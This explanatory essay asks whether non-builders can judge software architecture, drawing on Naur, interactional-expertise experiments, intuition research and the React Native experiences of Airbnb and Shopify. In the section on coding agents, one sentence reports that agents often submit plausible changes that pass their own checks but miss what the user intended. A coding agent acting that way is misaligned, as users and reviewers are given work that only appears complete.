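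The study gives little evidence about recovering the reasons for a design. A model inferred the statement of intent from the software, and Sas and colleagues themselves say the original stakeholders' intent cannot be recovered. An agent can also follow a description of an architecture without information about why the authors chose it.

The researchers used an AI evaluator, GPT-6 Luna, to rate the documents for 1,000 projects from 1 to 5. Documents written by the best of three models averaged 4.1 for clarity but 3.0 for correctness. The sections on quality attributes and similar constraints, which an architecture reviewer needs most, were rated 2.5, compared with 3.8 for the sections on what the software should do. The evaluator was consistent over three runs, but that does not show it was right, and nobody compared its ratings with human judgements. The results of the rebuilding do not depend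 on the evaluator.

None of this tests Naur's claim about revival directly, since the agents wrote new libraries rather than extending old ones. In a closer test, new teams would receive the old code and the recovered documents and add a function, and the original authors would judge the results without knowing who had which documents.

### Whether a coding agent has a theory

If a coding agent wrote the system, a reviewer may wonder whether the agent can be interviewed in place of a human author. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke thinks that agents do build theories in Naur's sense, because they make changes that work and their logs show them forming, testing and revising hypotheses about a program. He admits that an agent might instead be matching patterns from its training data or building only local theories, and he leaves open whether agents can build theories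 of every kind of program. The bigger problem, in his view, is that agents cannot retain a theory and must rebuild it each time they start, which leaves them permanently in the position of Naur's new team.

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that language models only appear to have a theory. The essay quotes Ryle's comparison of a theory to a path. A farmer can stroll along a finished path, but making it took digging and fetching gravel. Dave argues that models train on the finished texts that other people's work produced and do not do that work themselves.

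This objection is stronger against a model that only completes text than against an agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries something else. Ryle and Naur also describe having a theory in terms of what a person can do. If an agent could explain, justify and extend a compiler as well as group A, it would be hard to say what it lacked by that standard. Naur argues that a theory is bound to human beings because the necessary sense of similarity cannot be reduced to rules. But language models learn from examples, without being given explicit rules for recognising similarities.

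Experiments support a modest version of Goedecke's view. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two models as they worked on programming tasks. The classifiers predicted fairly well whether the current program passed its tests, with a best score of 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also predicted, somewhat better than chance, the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. So the models' internal states contain information about whether a program works, although some of it may reflect how easy the task is. The study did not look for the reasons behind a design in those states.

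In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) had six models explore small artificial programs and write down a map of the structure after every three actions. The two best models found more of the connections than simple automated searches did. Another model built a partial map, then left 12 correct connections out of its next report. These results are preliminary, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Sapunov also notes that a model may represent more than it writes down.

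These findings suggest asking an agent questions whose answers the reviewer can check. The reviewer can ask what happens to a refund when the network fails, then run that case. The reviewer can also ask which existing parts the agent would use to add instalments, the kind of question that exposed group B's misunderstanding. Someone who knows the system may still have to judge the answer. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) notes that agents often submit plausible changes that pass their own checks but do not do what the user intended.

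Questions about past reasons are harder. An agent in a new session does not remember choosing the database, so it can only report what the records contain or work out a likely reason, as a newly hired programmer would. A reviewer should ask it to say which it is doing and to point to the record. Some agents display their reasoning as they work, and a saved copy is better evidence than an explanation written months later. But Catalan, Dizon and colleagues observe in *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) that research has not yet established how well such displays explain an agent's decisions to software engineers. The engineer who requested the system may not know the reasons either, having left the choice to the agent. The reviewer can still ask whether the database suits the bank's present needs, because the answer does not depend on why the agent chose it.

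## Have people who never did the work been shown to judge it well?

Naur's fault-finders worked full time on the monitoring system and knew it well, though they may not have written it. A stronger test of whether people must do the work to judge it would use people who have spent years among practitioners without ever doing it themselves. Researchers have studied such people mostly outside software, in physics, sport and everyday life.

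### Learning a field through conversation

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the history of a distinction the two sociologists first published in 2002. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a scientific instrument. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk and judge as practitioners do, gained by talking with them rather than by doing the work. People who do the work normally have both. Someone with only interactional expertise has usually spent years among practitioners, because much of what they know never appears in print. Collins and Evans do not accept lectures as a substitute, so someone who had only taken courses in software architecture would not have interactional expertise in it.

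Their main example is Collins's own time among physicists who look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space produced by events such as colliding stars. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) argues that an outsider can learn this field by talking to the physicists, because they learn most of it that way too. Each physicist masters one or two specialities, such as building part of a detector, and has to understand the others well enough to coordinate with colleagues. An outsider therefore lacks only the one or two specialities that each insider has mastered. Software teams are similar, since the programmer who writes the refund code may never have set up a network and relies on what the network engineer says about it.

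However, the specialities may not be so separate. A physicist who has spent a year looking for a fault in one instrument may understand a colleague's account of a fault in another better than an outsider would. If so, doing some of the work helps a person understand the rest, and the outsider is at a greater disadvantage than Collins suggests.

Collins and Evans also make the bold conjecture that the most fluent outsider would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They admit that they did not really believe it when they began one set of experiments. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) goes further and claims that fluent outsiders who cannot do the work can still make practical judgements as good as practitioners'. An organisation choosing reviewers needs to know whether this second claim is true, but most of the experiments tested only the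 first.

### Passing as a practitioner

In an imitation game, a judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has shown some interactional expertise.

Collins and Evans began running games of this kind in 2004 and published results with Ribeiro and Hall in 2006. According to the summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*, colour-blind people passed as people who see colours, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another first, could not pass as having it, because few of them had spent much time with people who do. In a later experiment, blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, by 86% to 13% according to Collins. The groups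 in these experiments were small, but the pattern fits the theory, since blind people constantly talk to sighted people and few sighted people often talk to blind people.

Someone may pass in conversation as a person who has done the work and still be unable to judge it. A colour-blind person, for example, may be able to explain why a red tie clashes with a pink shirt but be unable to pick the two out of a wardrobe.

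The physics test is closer to a review. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist in the field set seven technical questions. Collins, who is not a physicist, answered them, and so did a second physicist from the field. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two took Collins for the physicist. The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of personal style.

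Spotting a flaw in a new detector would be much harder. The questions were about matters that physicists already understood and discussed, so Collins could have learned the answers in conversation. He could not learn about a flaw that way if nobody had noticed it yet. Finding one may also require a calculation, and Collins says he could not do calculations in this field. Besides, the judges were trying to work out who had written the answers, and an answer could sound like a physicist's and still contain a mistake that would ruin a detector.

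### Marking the answers

In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test, in which people also marked the answers. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work answered eight new questions. Markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

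| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

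The physicists gave Collins almost as many points as they gave one another. The last column is more relevant to reviewers because it shows how Collins, who had never done the work, judged other people's answers. He clearly separated the specialists from everyone else, as the specialists themselves did. The two social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone about the same score, as did one of two physicists from another university who worked on other subjects. The second physicist gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19. For this task, years of conversation with specialists seem to have been at least as useful as a career in another branch of physics.

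This is good evidence that a person can learn to recognise sound answers without doing the work, but it comes from one unusually dedicated person. Collins had been in contact with the field since 1972 and had spent about ten years travelling to nearly all its conferences, which few architecture reviewers could match.

The test also showed where Collins's knowledge was weak. One question asked which sources of noise, meaning disturbances that can hide a signal, the designers of a possible future detector would reduce by building it underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape changes in air density caused by wind, which a shallow site would do, and he marked the physicists' answers wrong. His explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground were the serious problem, and escaping those requires a much deeper site. If Collins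 had been reviewing a design for a shallow detector, he might have confidently approved it. A physicist who had left the field at the same time could have made the same mistake.

Another question was more like an architecture review. Two teams had designed detectors with the same range, but one was more sensitive overall and the other could pick up slightly lower frequencies. The question was whether both would measure a pair of colliding stars equally well. Collins reports that he was weak on how low frequencies affect such measurements. He thinks a short conversation would have filled the gap, which is probably true if a person already knows the gap exists.

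Outsiders take longer to acquire other knowledge, such as which sources specialists distrust. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had earlier claimed to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking those detections to gamma-ray bursts. To outsiders it looked like a major discovery. None of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber. A software reviewer can make a similar mistake by believing a database company's claims about how well its product recovers from failures, when engineers who use the product have learned to ignore those claims.

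### An argument over a real design

Collins also questioned a real design in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish thought the team understood the noise well enough to go ahead because it had tested a 40-metre prototype. The new detectors would be a hundred times as long, so they would be sensitive enough if they had no more noise than the prototype.

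Collins and Evans reproduce part of the exchange. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors needed to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, but said this would be "technical" noise that hard work could remove, not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had never built a detector, but he could see that a prototype did not fully support the conclusion its builders drew from it. Software reviewers look for the same sort of gap. If a team has tested a payment system on one server and plans to run it on twenty, the test shows nothing about how the servers will coordinate. However, Collins based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected scientist on the project, and also cited a previous director's warning that noise appeared whenever the arrangement changed. He might not have found the gap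 without them. An outside reviewer who relies on staff in this way could still be valuable to an organisation, since staff may have worries that their managers have dismissed and the reviewer can raise again.

The exchange does not show whose judgement was better. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, but with upgraded instruments. In 2004 Collins conceded that interactional expertise is hardly ever enough for judgements like the one about noise. His reason was that Barish had to act on the judgement and take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. That is a reason to leave the decision with Barish, but it doesn't mean Barish was more likely to be right.

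Collins also points out that scientific projects routinely rely on people who have not done the work they judge. Peer reviewers, for example, have seldom used the exact methods they assess. A 2007 paper by Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's former project manager, discusses interviews with two directors of large projects who had to make technical decisions in sciences to which they had never contributed. But organisations may trust such people without knowing how often they are right. The directors also used what Collins and Sanders call referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied in another. In that respect they are more like a games programmer reviewing a bank's payment system than someone who has never programmed.

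### Disputes about the imitation game

Philosophers objected to the idea early on. Selinger and Mix (2004) argue in *On interactional expertise* that Collins misunderstands the role of the body in knowledge and treats activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as if they were equally knowledgeable. A journalist who interviews engineers twice a year and a director who works with them daily may both talk convincingly, but an organisation would be unwise to assume they are equally good reviewers.

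Ribeiro (a co-author of the 2006 paper) and Lima made a more detailed attack, arguing that the type of contact people have with a practice limits how well they can understand it. People learn more about steelmaking by standing beside the furnace than by talking about it, and more still by making steel. Ribeiro and Lima also say that the imitation game mainly measures the judge's skill at asking revealing questions. For example, colour-blind judges can catch pretenders with a question about traffic lights, because they know that other people wrongly think colour-blind people go by the position of the lamps. Judges who see colours may not know what to ask, so colour-blind people can pass too easily.

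Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge affects the result, but reply that the pretender still has to give plausible answers and must have learned them from somewhere. This is a good argument that pretenders know something, but it doesn't show how much, just as an easy exam cannot distinguish a fair student from an excellent one. Collins and Evans also agree that being near the work makes learning more efficient, but deny that it is necessary. They say that trainees who found a site visit helpful might have learned as much from longer conversations. Reviewers need not wait for this dispute to end, because spending a day beside the engineers who keep a system running takes little effort.

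In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) no longer let the judge choose the questions. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers scored how well each group of judges told real from fake among the descriptions that were supposed to come from blind people, with zero meaning no better than guessing.

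| Judges | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 46 | 0.94 |
| Sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 39 | 0.68 |
| Sighted people who seldom met blind people | 136 | 0.44 |

The specialists had worked in the profession for 13 years on average, so they are a good example of people who know an activity closely without having to do it. Their score fits the idea that contact teaches part of what experience does, but their small lead over the other sighted judges could be due to chance. The judges may also have relied on the length of the descriptions, a clue unrelated to blindness, since the genuine ones averaged 338 words and the fakes 184.

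Another result counts against the earlier experiments. Arsal and colleagues expected that sighted judges could not catch blind people pretending to be sighted, but judges who seldom met blind people did better than chance, scoring 0.67. Even after a lifetime of conversation, blind people apparently still differed from sighted people in ways that others could notice.

### Predicting free throws

Some of the clearest evidence that doing the work matters comes from basketball. In *Action Anticipation and Motor Resonance in Elite Basketball Players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues tested ten elite players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. Each group watched films of a player taking free throws, stopped at different points, and had to say whether the ball would go in or that they didn't know.

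The players predicted the results of the throws earlier and more accurately than the coaches and journalists, who had comparable experience of watching the game. They were already more accurate before the ball left the thrower's hands, which suggests that they were reading the thrower's body movements. The researchers also stimulated the viewers' brains magnetically and measured the response in their muscles. Watching basketball throws increased this response in the players and in the coaches and journalists, but only the players showed a change at a particular moment in throws that were going to miss.

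The coaches and journalists had seen a great many free throws and learned immediately whether each one went in, so watching with good feedback was not enough to match the players. Players may have done better because they can link what they see to how their own arms and hands feel during a good or bad throw. But the researchers did not assign people to become players, and those who reach the top may have been unusually good at reading movement from the start. The experiment also does not show that players are better at choosing tactics, which is a larger part of a coach's job.

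An architecture has no comparable bodily cue, and a reviewer does not have to judge it in half a second. The nearest equivalent may be the frustration of a programmer who keeps having to work around a framework. A reviewer who has never used the framework could miss this, but can try making a small change with it, or ask the team how long their last five changes took and what delayed them.

### Coaches and team leaders who used to compete

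In *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), a study of about 15,000 professional basketball games, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald found that former star players made the most successful coaches. A coach's success as a player some twenty years earlier strongly predicted the team's results.

Better judgement is one possible reason, since former stars may choose better tactics or recognise talent sooner. But players may also follow an instruction more willingly when it comes from someone they admired as children. The ambition that made someone a star may make them work harder as a coach. Club owners may hire famous names for teams that already have good prospects. The effect could also be larger than it appears, because a coach who never played professionally probably had to show exceptional ability in some other way to be hired.

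To test judgement alone, researchers could ask coaches to predict which of two unfamiliar line-ups would do better, then compare the predictions with the results. In software, reviewers' reputations also make judgement hard to measure. If a famous engineer and an unknown one report the same fault, the team may fix it only when the famous one reports it. The system would then improve more after the famous engineer's review, even though both engineers had judged it equally well.

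Goodall and Pogrebna, in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (2015), studied the heads of Formula 1 racing teams. Successful heads were more likely to have started their careers as drivers or mechanics than as professional managers or engineers with degrees. This supports choosing leaders who know the main activity of the business, but it fits poorly with the view that designers judge best. The engineers' work is the closest to software architecture because they design the cars, whereas drivers use them. Team heads also hire staff, raise money and settle quarrels, and the study did not measure how well they could assess a car's design.

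### When doing the work matters

These studies suggest several conditions under which having done the work should help someone judge it. None of the studies looked at people reviewing software, so the ratings below are inferences that experiments on software reviewers could overturn.

| Condition | How far it applies to architecture review |
|---|---|
| The judge has to read a moving body in a fraction of a second | Hardly at all. Reviewers use documents, code and interviews, and can take days. |
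| Practitioners cannot put what they know into words | Partly. Engineers can usually describe past failures, but may find it harder to say why a design is awkward to change. |
| The judge cannot calculate or run a test | A little for speed and availability, and a lot for ease of change. |
| The field changes quickly | A lot, though it also affects former builders. |
| The judge has to lead the people who do the work | A little. Reviewers need the team's cooperation but do not manage it. |

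On these ratings, a non-builder has the best chance of correctly judging defects that can be traced step by step, such as a database whose failure would stop all three servers. The risk of error is greater when predicting whether a design will still be easy to change in ten years, because there is little to calculate and the relevant experience may be the hardest to explain.

People who build a system do not always see how their design decisions turn out. Unlike a basketball player, who sees the result of every throw, a programmer who leaves after the first release may never learn which parts of the design later caused trouble.

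## How do designers learn which framework or structure to choose?

A programmer who stays with a system long enough can see how its design turns out. Suppose a bank's team builds its payment system on a framework that supplies login pages and database access, which saves two months of work. Three years later, the framework's makers stop fixing security holes in the version the bank uses. Moving to the new version takes four programmers three months. One of them notices that most of that time went into changing payment rules the team had written in the framework's own style. On the next project, that programmer keeps the payment rules in separate code so an upgrade will affect less of the system.

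Designers learn many trade-offs by tracing drawbacks that appear later back to the original choice, whether or not they made it themselves. When they upgrade a framework, they find out how much code depends on it. When the system fails, they see which parts stop working together. Hiring shows them how many engineers know the framework and want to use it, and requests for new functions show them which changes the structure makes awkward.

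### How the lesson gets lost

Somebody has to connect a later problem with the choice that caused it, which is difficult when years have passed and people have left. Some of the best evidence concerns architectural technical debt, the future work created by structural decisions that are convenient now. In *Measure It?*, Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues (2015) surveyed staff at two multinational companies and a government research laboratory. Of the 1,831 people who began the survey, 536 answered every question. When 544 people ranked 14 possible sources of debt on their own project, 54% put bad architecture choices among the top three. Of the examples people described in their own words, 73% were architectural, a category that included choices of framework and library. One respondent's team had needed about four person-years to move a product to a smaller chip because its designers had not planned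 for such changes.

Most of the decisions behind the debt were made long ago by other people. Ernst and colleagues add that many may have looked correct at the time. The staff who dealt with the consequences therefore had to work out what each decision had been for. Among respondents whose systems were at least six years old, 89% agreed that architecture was a significant source of debt, compared with 80% of those whose systems were less than three years old. That fits the idea that architectural problems take years to appear, but the association between system age and agreement was weak.

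The survey shows what engineers blame for their difficulties, which may differ from what caused them. People who answer a survey about technical debt probably have more of it than most. The researchers also admit that their institute's reputation for work on architecture may have influenced the answers, although the opening questions did not mention architecture. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) still described large studies as rare and called the 2015 survey the largest so far.

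Even people who stay can blame the wrong cause. One engineer told Ernst and colleagues about a group of classes (units of code) that the original designers meant for checking data in a database. Later programmers who did not know this added all kinds of other database code to them. A newcomer who finds the result unmanageable could conclude that the original structure was bad, when it may have been sound but poorly explained.

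The team also never sees what would have happened with the option it rejected. If the bank's upgrade took three months, another framework might have needed six, or none. Sometimes nobody considered another option. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe how fire commanders usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they foresee a problem they cannot fix. They say researchers have found the same pattern in system design. A designer who chose a framework this way has no specific alternative to compare the result with.

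Good decisions are also harder to notice than bad ones, because people rarely discuss a change that went smoothly. In *Technical Credit*, Bucaioni, Gorton and Pelliccione (2026) surveyed 31 software professionals about design work that brings benefits later, a counterpart to technical debt. The respondents found the idea very appealing, but it has no agreed definition yet.

### When experience gives reliable intuition

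Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked well. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs reliably connected with what happens next. The person must also have had enough chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

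Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Stock traders may have as much practice, but publicly available information is unlikely to contain good cues to how a share will perform, because the price would already reflect them. People can feel equally sure of an intuition whether or not it comes from skill.

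The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. His example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. The physician did not wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and the hunches came true.

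An architect who doubts a new framework may allow it only in a minor part of the system and give the work to the least experienced programmers. When the result is poor, the architect feels vindicated. An enthusiast who gives the same framework to the best team could become just as confident that the framework is good.

The environment is kinder to designers judging some consequences of a framework than others. The ratings below are inferences from how software projects usually run, and nobody has measured them.

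| What the designer has to judge | When feedback comes | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly programmers can write an ordinary screen | Within days | Clear |
| Whether the program runs fast enough on cheap phones | Within days, if someone tests it | Clear for the phones tested |
| How much work upgrades will take | After months or years | Fairly clear to whoever does them |
| Whether the company can hire people to work with it | After a year or more | Unclear, since pay and reputation also matter |
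| Whether the structure will suit changes ten years ahead | After many years | Very unclear |

A designer could therefore have excellent intuition about some consequences of a framework and almost none about others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer whose guesses about programming speed are usually right may place too much trust in an equally confident guess about the framework's effects over the next ten years.

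These conditions apply to judgements that come to mind without analysis. Where designers learn little from experience, they can still calculate, read about other projects or build a prototype, which shows some of the consequences sooner. A team can also improve the feedback it gets. Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon who found Hogarth's idea useful for many problems, writes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* that "we must build kind systems". A team choosing a framework could write down how much work it expects each upgrade to take and compare this with the actual figure a year later.

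### React Native at Airbnb and Shopify

Two companies published unusually detailed accounts of React Native, a framework Facebook released in 2015, and reached different verdicts. Companies that wanted an app on both iPhones and Android phones traditionally wrote it twice, using each system's own language and tools. Engineers call this native development. React Native lets them write most of the app once in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and turns their description of each screen into the phone's own buttons and lists.

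Airbnb, the home-rental company, adopted React Native in 2016. According to *Why Airbnb has pivoted away from React Native*, an article based on an interview with the Airbnb engineer Gabriel Peal, the company had too few mobile developers to meet demand, but most of its developers already knew React, the web library the framework is based on. Furrow lists the company's four goals: to move faster, to match the quality of native apps, to write each feature once, and to make developers' work more pleasant. After two years, Airbnb had 220 screens and 120,000 lines of React Native code, according to Fragmented's *Sunsetting ReactNative at AirBnb with Gabriel Peal* (2018). That was only 15–20% of the mobile code, because Airbnb had added the framework to existing native apps.

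On 19 June 2018 Airbnb announced that it would move from React Native back to native development. Its engineers had built some features very quickly with React Native, but they still had to write native code for networking, navigation and advanced maps. Some bugs took weeks to find. On certain phones, parts of the app appeared white. The engineers stopped this by not initializing a standard image library, but they never understood why that worked. When they needed a fix to React Native itself, they sometimes had to wait almost a month for the next release.

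Willison (2018) reports that 63% of the Airbnb engineers surveyed would have chosen React Native again, and 74% would consider it for a new project. Airbnb could still have been right to leave it, because engineers answering the survey could think mainly about their own work, while the company also had to recruit. React Native divided opinion among mobile engineers, which made it harder for Airbnb to hire good native engineers.

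Other companies were reaching both conclusions at the time. ADTmag (2018) reported that Udacity, an online education company, had also adopted React Native in 2016 and dropped it. But five days before Airbnb's announcement, React Native (2018) said in a status report that Facebook was using the framework more than ever. Facebook had used it to build all of Marketplace, a section of its app that 800 million people used each month.

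Shopify, which makes software for online shops, tried React Native in 2015 and rejected it, mainly because it was slow and supported Android poorly. Three teams tried it again in 2019, and Shopify described the results in 2020. The team that rewrote Arrive, a package-tracking app, felt twice as productive as with native development. The engineers had guessed that about 80% of their code would work on both iPhones and Android phones, but the figure was 95% for Arrive and 99% for Compass, an app for new business owners. Shopify then decided to build all its new mobile apps with React Native.

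By January 2025 Shopify had moved every app to React Native and considered the change a success. It also reported then that debugging was worse than in native development and that each new version of React Native took significant work to adopt. It had given the updates to a small, rotating group of developers so that everyone else could work on features. This is sensible, but it means that most developers never learn from experience how much work an update takes.

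Shopify has since changed its mind about React Native as well. Willison (2026) noted the announcement on 10 September. Shopify explained that coding agents could now translate features between iPhone and Android and help with testing and review, so building each app twice took less work than before. It still called React Native the right choice for 2020.

| | Airbnb | Shopify |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted React Native | 2016 | 2020, after rejecting it in 2015 and holding trials in 2019 |
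| First used it for | Parts of large native apps | Whole apps, either new or rewritten |
| Extent of use | 15–20% of the mobile code | Every app by 2025 |
| Decided to leave | 2018 | 2026 |
| Main reasons for leaving | Technical and organisational problems, including hiring | Coding agents had made native development cheaper |

### What the engineers were entitled to conclude

Farhan Thawar, the Shopify vice-president who announced the 2020 decision, gave three explanations for the difference in Software Engineering Daily's *Shopify React Native* (2020). Airbnb left in 2018, just as Facebook began investing heavily in improving the framework. Airbnb's native engineers had never really accepted React Native. Airbnb had also mixed native and React Native code in the same app, so its engineers needed to understand both and how they interacted.

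Thawar had not worked at Airbnb and had just committed Shopify to the framework, so he had a reason to favor these explanations. But Shopify later tested one of them by accident when it began moving its largest app to React Native gradually, which meant mixing the two kinds of code as Airbnb had done. Shopify reports in *Migrating our largest Mobile app to React Native* that the move would have taken four to five years at that pace, and that engineers had to make every change to the standard visual components three times. It changed its strategy after a few months. A company that liked the framework had run into the same difficulty as Airbnb, which is better evidence that mixing was a real cause than Thawar's opinion alone.

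Engineers at Airbnb in 2018 could therefore reasonably conclude that adding React Native to two large native apps takes a lot of work. They had learned much less about whether it would suit a new app, because Airbnb had mainly combined it with existing ones. The survey suggests that many of them saw this distinction, since more would consider React Native for a new project than would have repeated Airbnb's original choice.

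An engineer at Shopify in 2025 could conclude that React Native apps can be fast and reliable. However, Shopify had contributed code to the framework, helped manage its releases and built a library to make long lists scroll faster. A company with ten programmers could not do this, so it could not assume it would get the same results. Shopify also had not seen what its engineers would have achieved with five more years of native development. It did compare the options briefly, by building one version of its Point of Sale app natively for iPads and iPhones and another with React Native for Android. But the native team already had experienced iOS engineers, including many who had built the original app, so any difference could have come from the people or the devices.

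The history of Arrive, which later became the Shop app, shows how hard such comparisons are. Shopify moved it from native code to React Native in 2019 and back to native code in 2026. The iPhone version crashed less often after the first move, and the app's crash rate fell again after the second, when Shopify reports that the share of sessions without a crash rose from over 99.5% to over 99.95%. The choice of framework cannot by itself explain an improvement in both directions. A rewrite lets programmers who already know the product leave out years of accumulated code, and in 2026 they also removed some screens. An engineer who worked on only one of these rewrites could easily have credited the new technology with a benefit that came from starting again.

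The speed figures support native development more strongly because they have a plausible explanation, which is that the native app has fewer layers of software between its code and the phone. The time to open the app fell from 3.2 to 2.5 seconds on iPhones and from 4.4 to 2.2 seconds on Android. But the old app had not yet moved to React Native's redesigned internal structure, and Shopify chose to go native instead of moving it, so we can't tell from these figures how the native app compares with an updated React Native app.

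### Learning from other people's failures

Shopify learned from another company's work as well as from its own projects. In 2018 it bought Tictail, a company that built everything with React Native, and learned from Tictail's engineers how far the framework had come since 2015. If people can learn as much from others' experience as from their own, a reviewer has less need to have built anything.

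The most relevant measurements come from surgery. In 2013 KC, Staats and Gino studied 71 heart surgeons who were learning a new procedure over about ten years, covering more than 6,500 operations. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The researchers suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or circumstances, and so see no reason to change. When a colleague fails, they are readier to look for something the colleague did wrong.

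If architects think the same way as the surgeons, an engineer whose framework choice went badly may blame the deadline, while engineers elsewhere ask what was wrong with the choice. An outside reviewer would then have an advantage over the system's designer. But surgeons repeat a similar operation many times and soon learn whether the patient survived, so they can learn from experience much more easily than architects can. The surgeons in the study had also all performed the operation themselves, so it shows that practitioners can learn from other practitioners' failures, but not that someone who had never operated would learn as much.

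After a serious failure, many software companies publish an incident report that explains what happened, why, and what the engineers changed. The investigators had access to the system, so readers get an informed account of how the failure relates to the design. A person could read fifty of these reports in a week and learn about more serious failures than most engineers will see firsthand in years. Reviewers who have never built software can read them too. A bank's risk officer who has read ten reports about backups that nobody had ever tried to restore will know to ask when the bank last restored a backup.

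Incident reports are more useful for learning about sudden failures than about gradual problems, because companies investigate a crashed database but usually not a structure that makes every change take a week longer. The reports leave out successes, so if twenty companies describe failures of the same database, a reader cannot tell whether it is unreliable or merely popular. Companies also choose what to publish, and may prefer a technical explanation to an embarrassing one about staffing.

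Airbnb's account of React Native did cover problems that develop slowly, but it still distorted the public record. Thawar told Software Engineering Daily that companies using the framework successfully had become reluctant to say so after Airbnb's detailed criticism. After Shopify announced its decision, he learned that the National Football League was also using it, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published its own account. An engineer relying on published accounts in 2019 would have seen mostly the failures.

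An experiment could show how far reading can replace experience. Researchers could ask builders and non-builders to review an unfamiliar design. Half of each group would first read the same set of incident reports, and the design would contain one of the flaws described in them. If the reports helped only the builders, people would need some practical experience before they could learn from other people's.

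### The case against experience

A designer's own experience usually covers few projects. Suppose framework A works well in 70% of projects of a certain type and framework B in 50%. A designer who has used each once has a 15% chance of seeing A fail and B succeed, and drawing the wrong conclusion. In half of cases both succeed or both fail, and the designer learns nothing about which is better. Even after ten projects with each, the worse framework would come out ahead about one time in eight. If each project took two years and the designer worked on them one at a time, these twenty projects would take forty years.

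Chance matters less when the designer can see why something happened. Airbnb's engineers could learn from a single project that a monthly release schedule can delay a correction by almost a month. One clear case can show a designer that a problem is possible and how it arises. But choosing between frameworks also depends on how often the problem occurs and whether the benefits outweigh it, and one case is much weaker evidence about those.

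Lessons about frameworks also go out of date. Infinite Red's *A decade of React Native*, by a consultancy that runs a conference on the framework, gives a timeline of the changes after Airbnb left. In 2019 Facebook introduced new software for running the JavaScript code, which made apps start faster and use less memory. A six-year redesign of the framework's internal structure became standard in 2024, and the developers removed the old structure in 2025. By then, much of what an engineer knew about why Airbnb's app was hard to debug in 2018 would have applied to parts of the framework that no longer existed.

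The hiring problem changed too. Orosz (2022), in *Is there a drop in native iOS and Android hiring at startups?*, reported that several founders saw startups moving away from native engineers, partly because React Native was becoming good enough. Four years later, coding agents weakened one of the main arguments for React Native. In each case, an accurate memory of what had happened could still have led engineers to the wrong choice.

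Some lessons last longer because they do not depend on a particular version. Airbnb and Shopify both found that running two structures side by side during a long migration is expensive, and the same is likely true of two databases or two payment systems. Building several different systems may help a designer tell which lessons will last, which is a better argument for broad experience than for long experience with one framework.

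Finally, people tend to favour what they know. Thawar compared the division at Airbnb to the rivalry between programmers who prefer the Java language and those who prefer Ruby, and said that experts in one set of tools may not want to try another. For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, Larios Vargas and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 115 more, and identified 26 factors that influence which library they choose. They describe the usual process as ad hoc. With so many factors and no agreed way to weigh them, a designer can justify nearly any library they already prefer.

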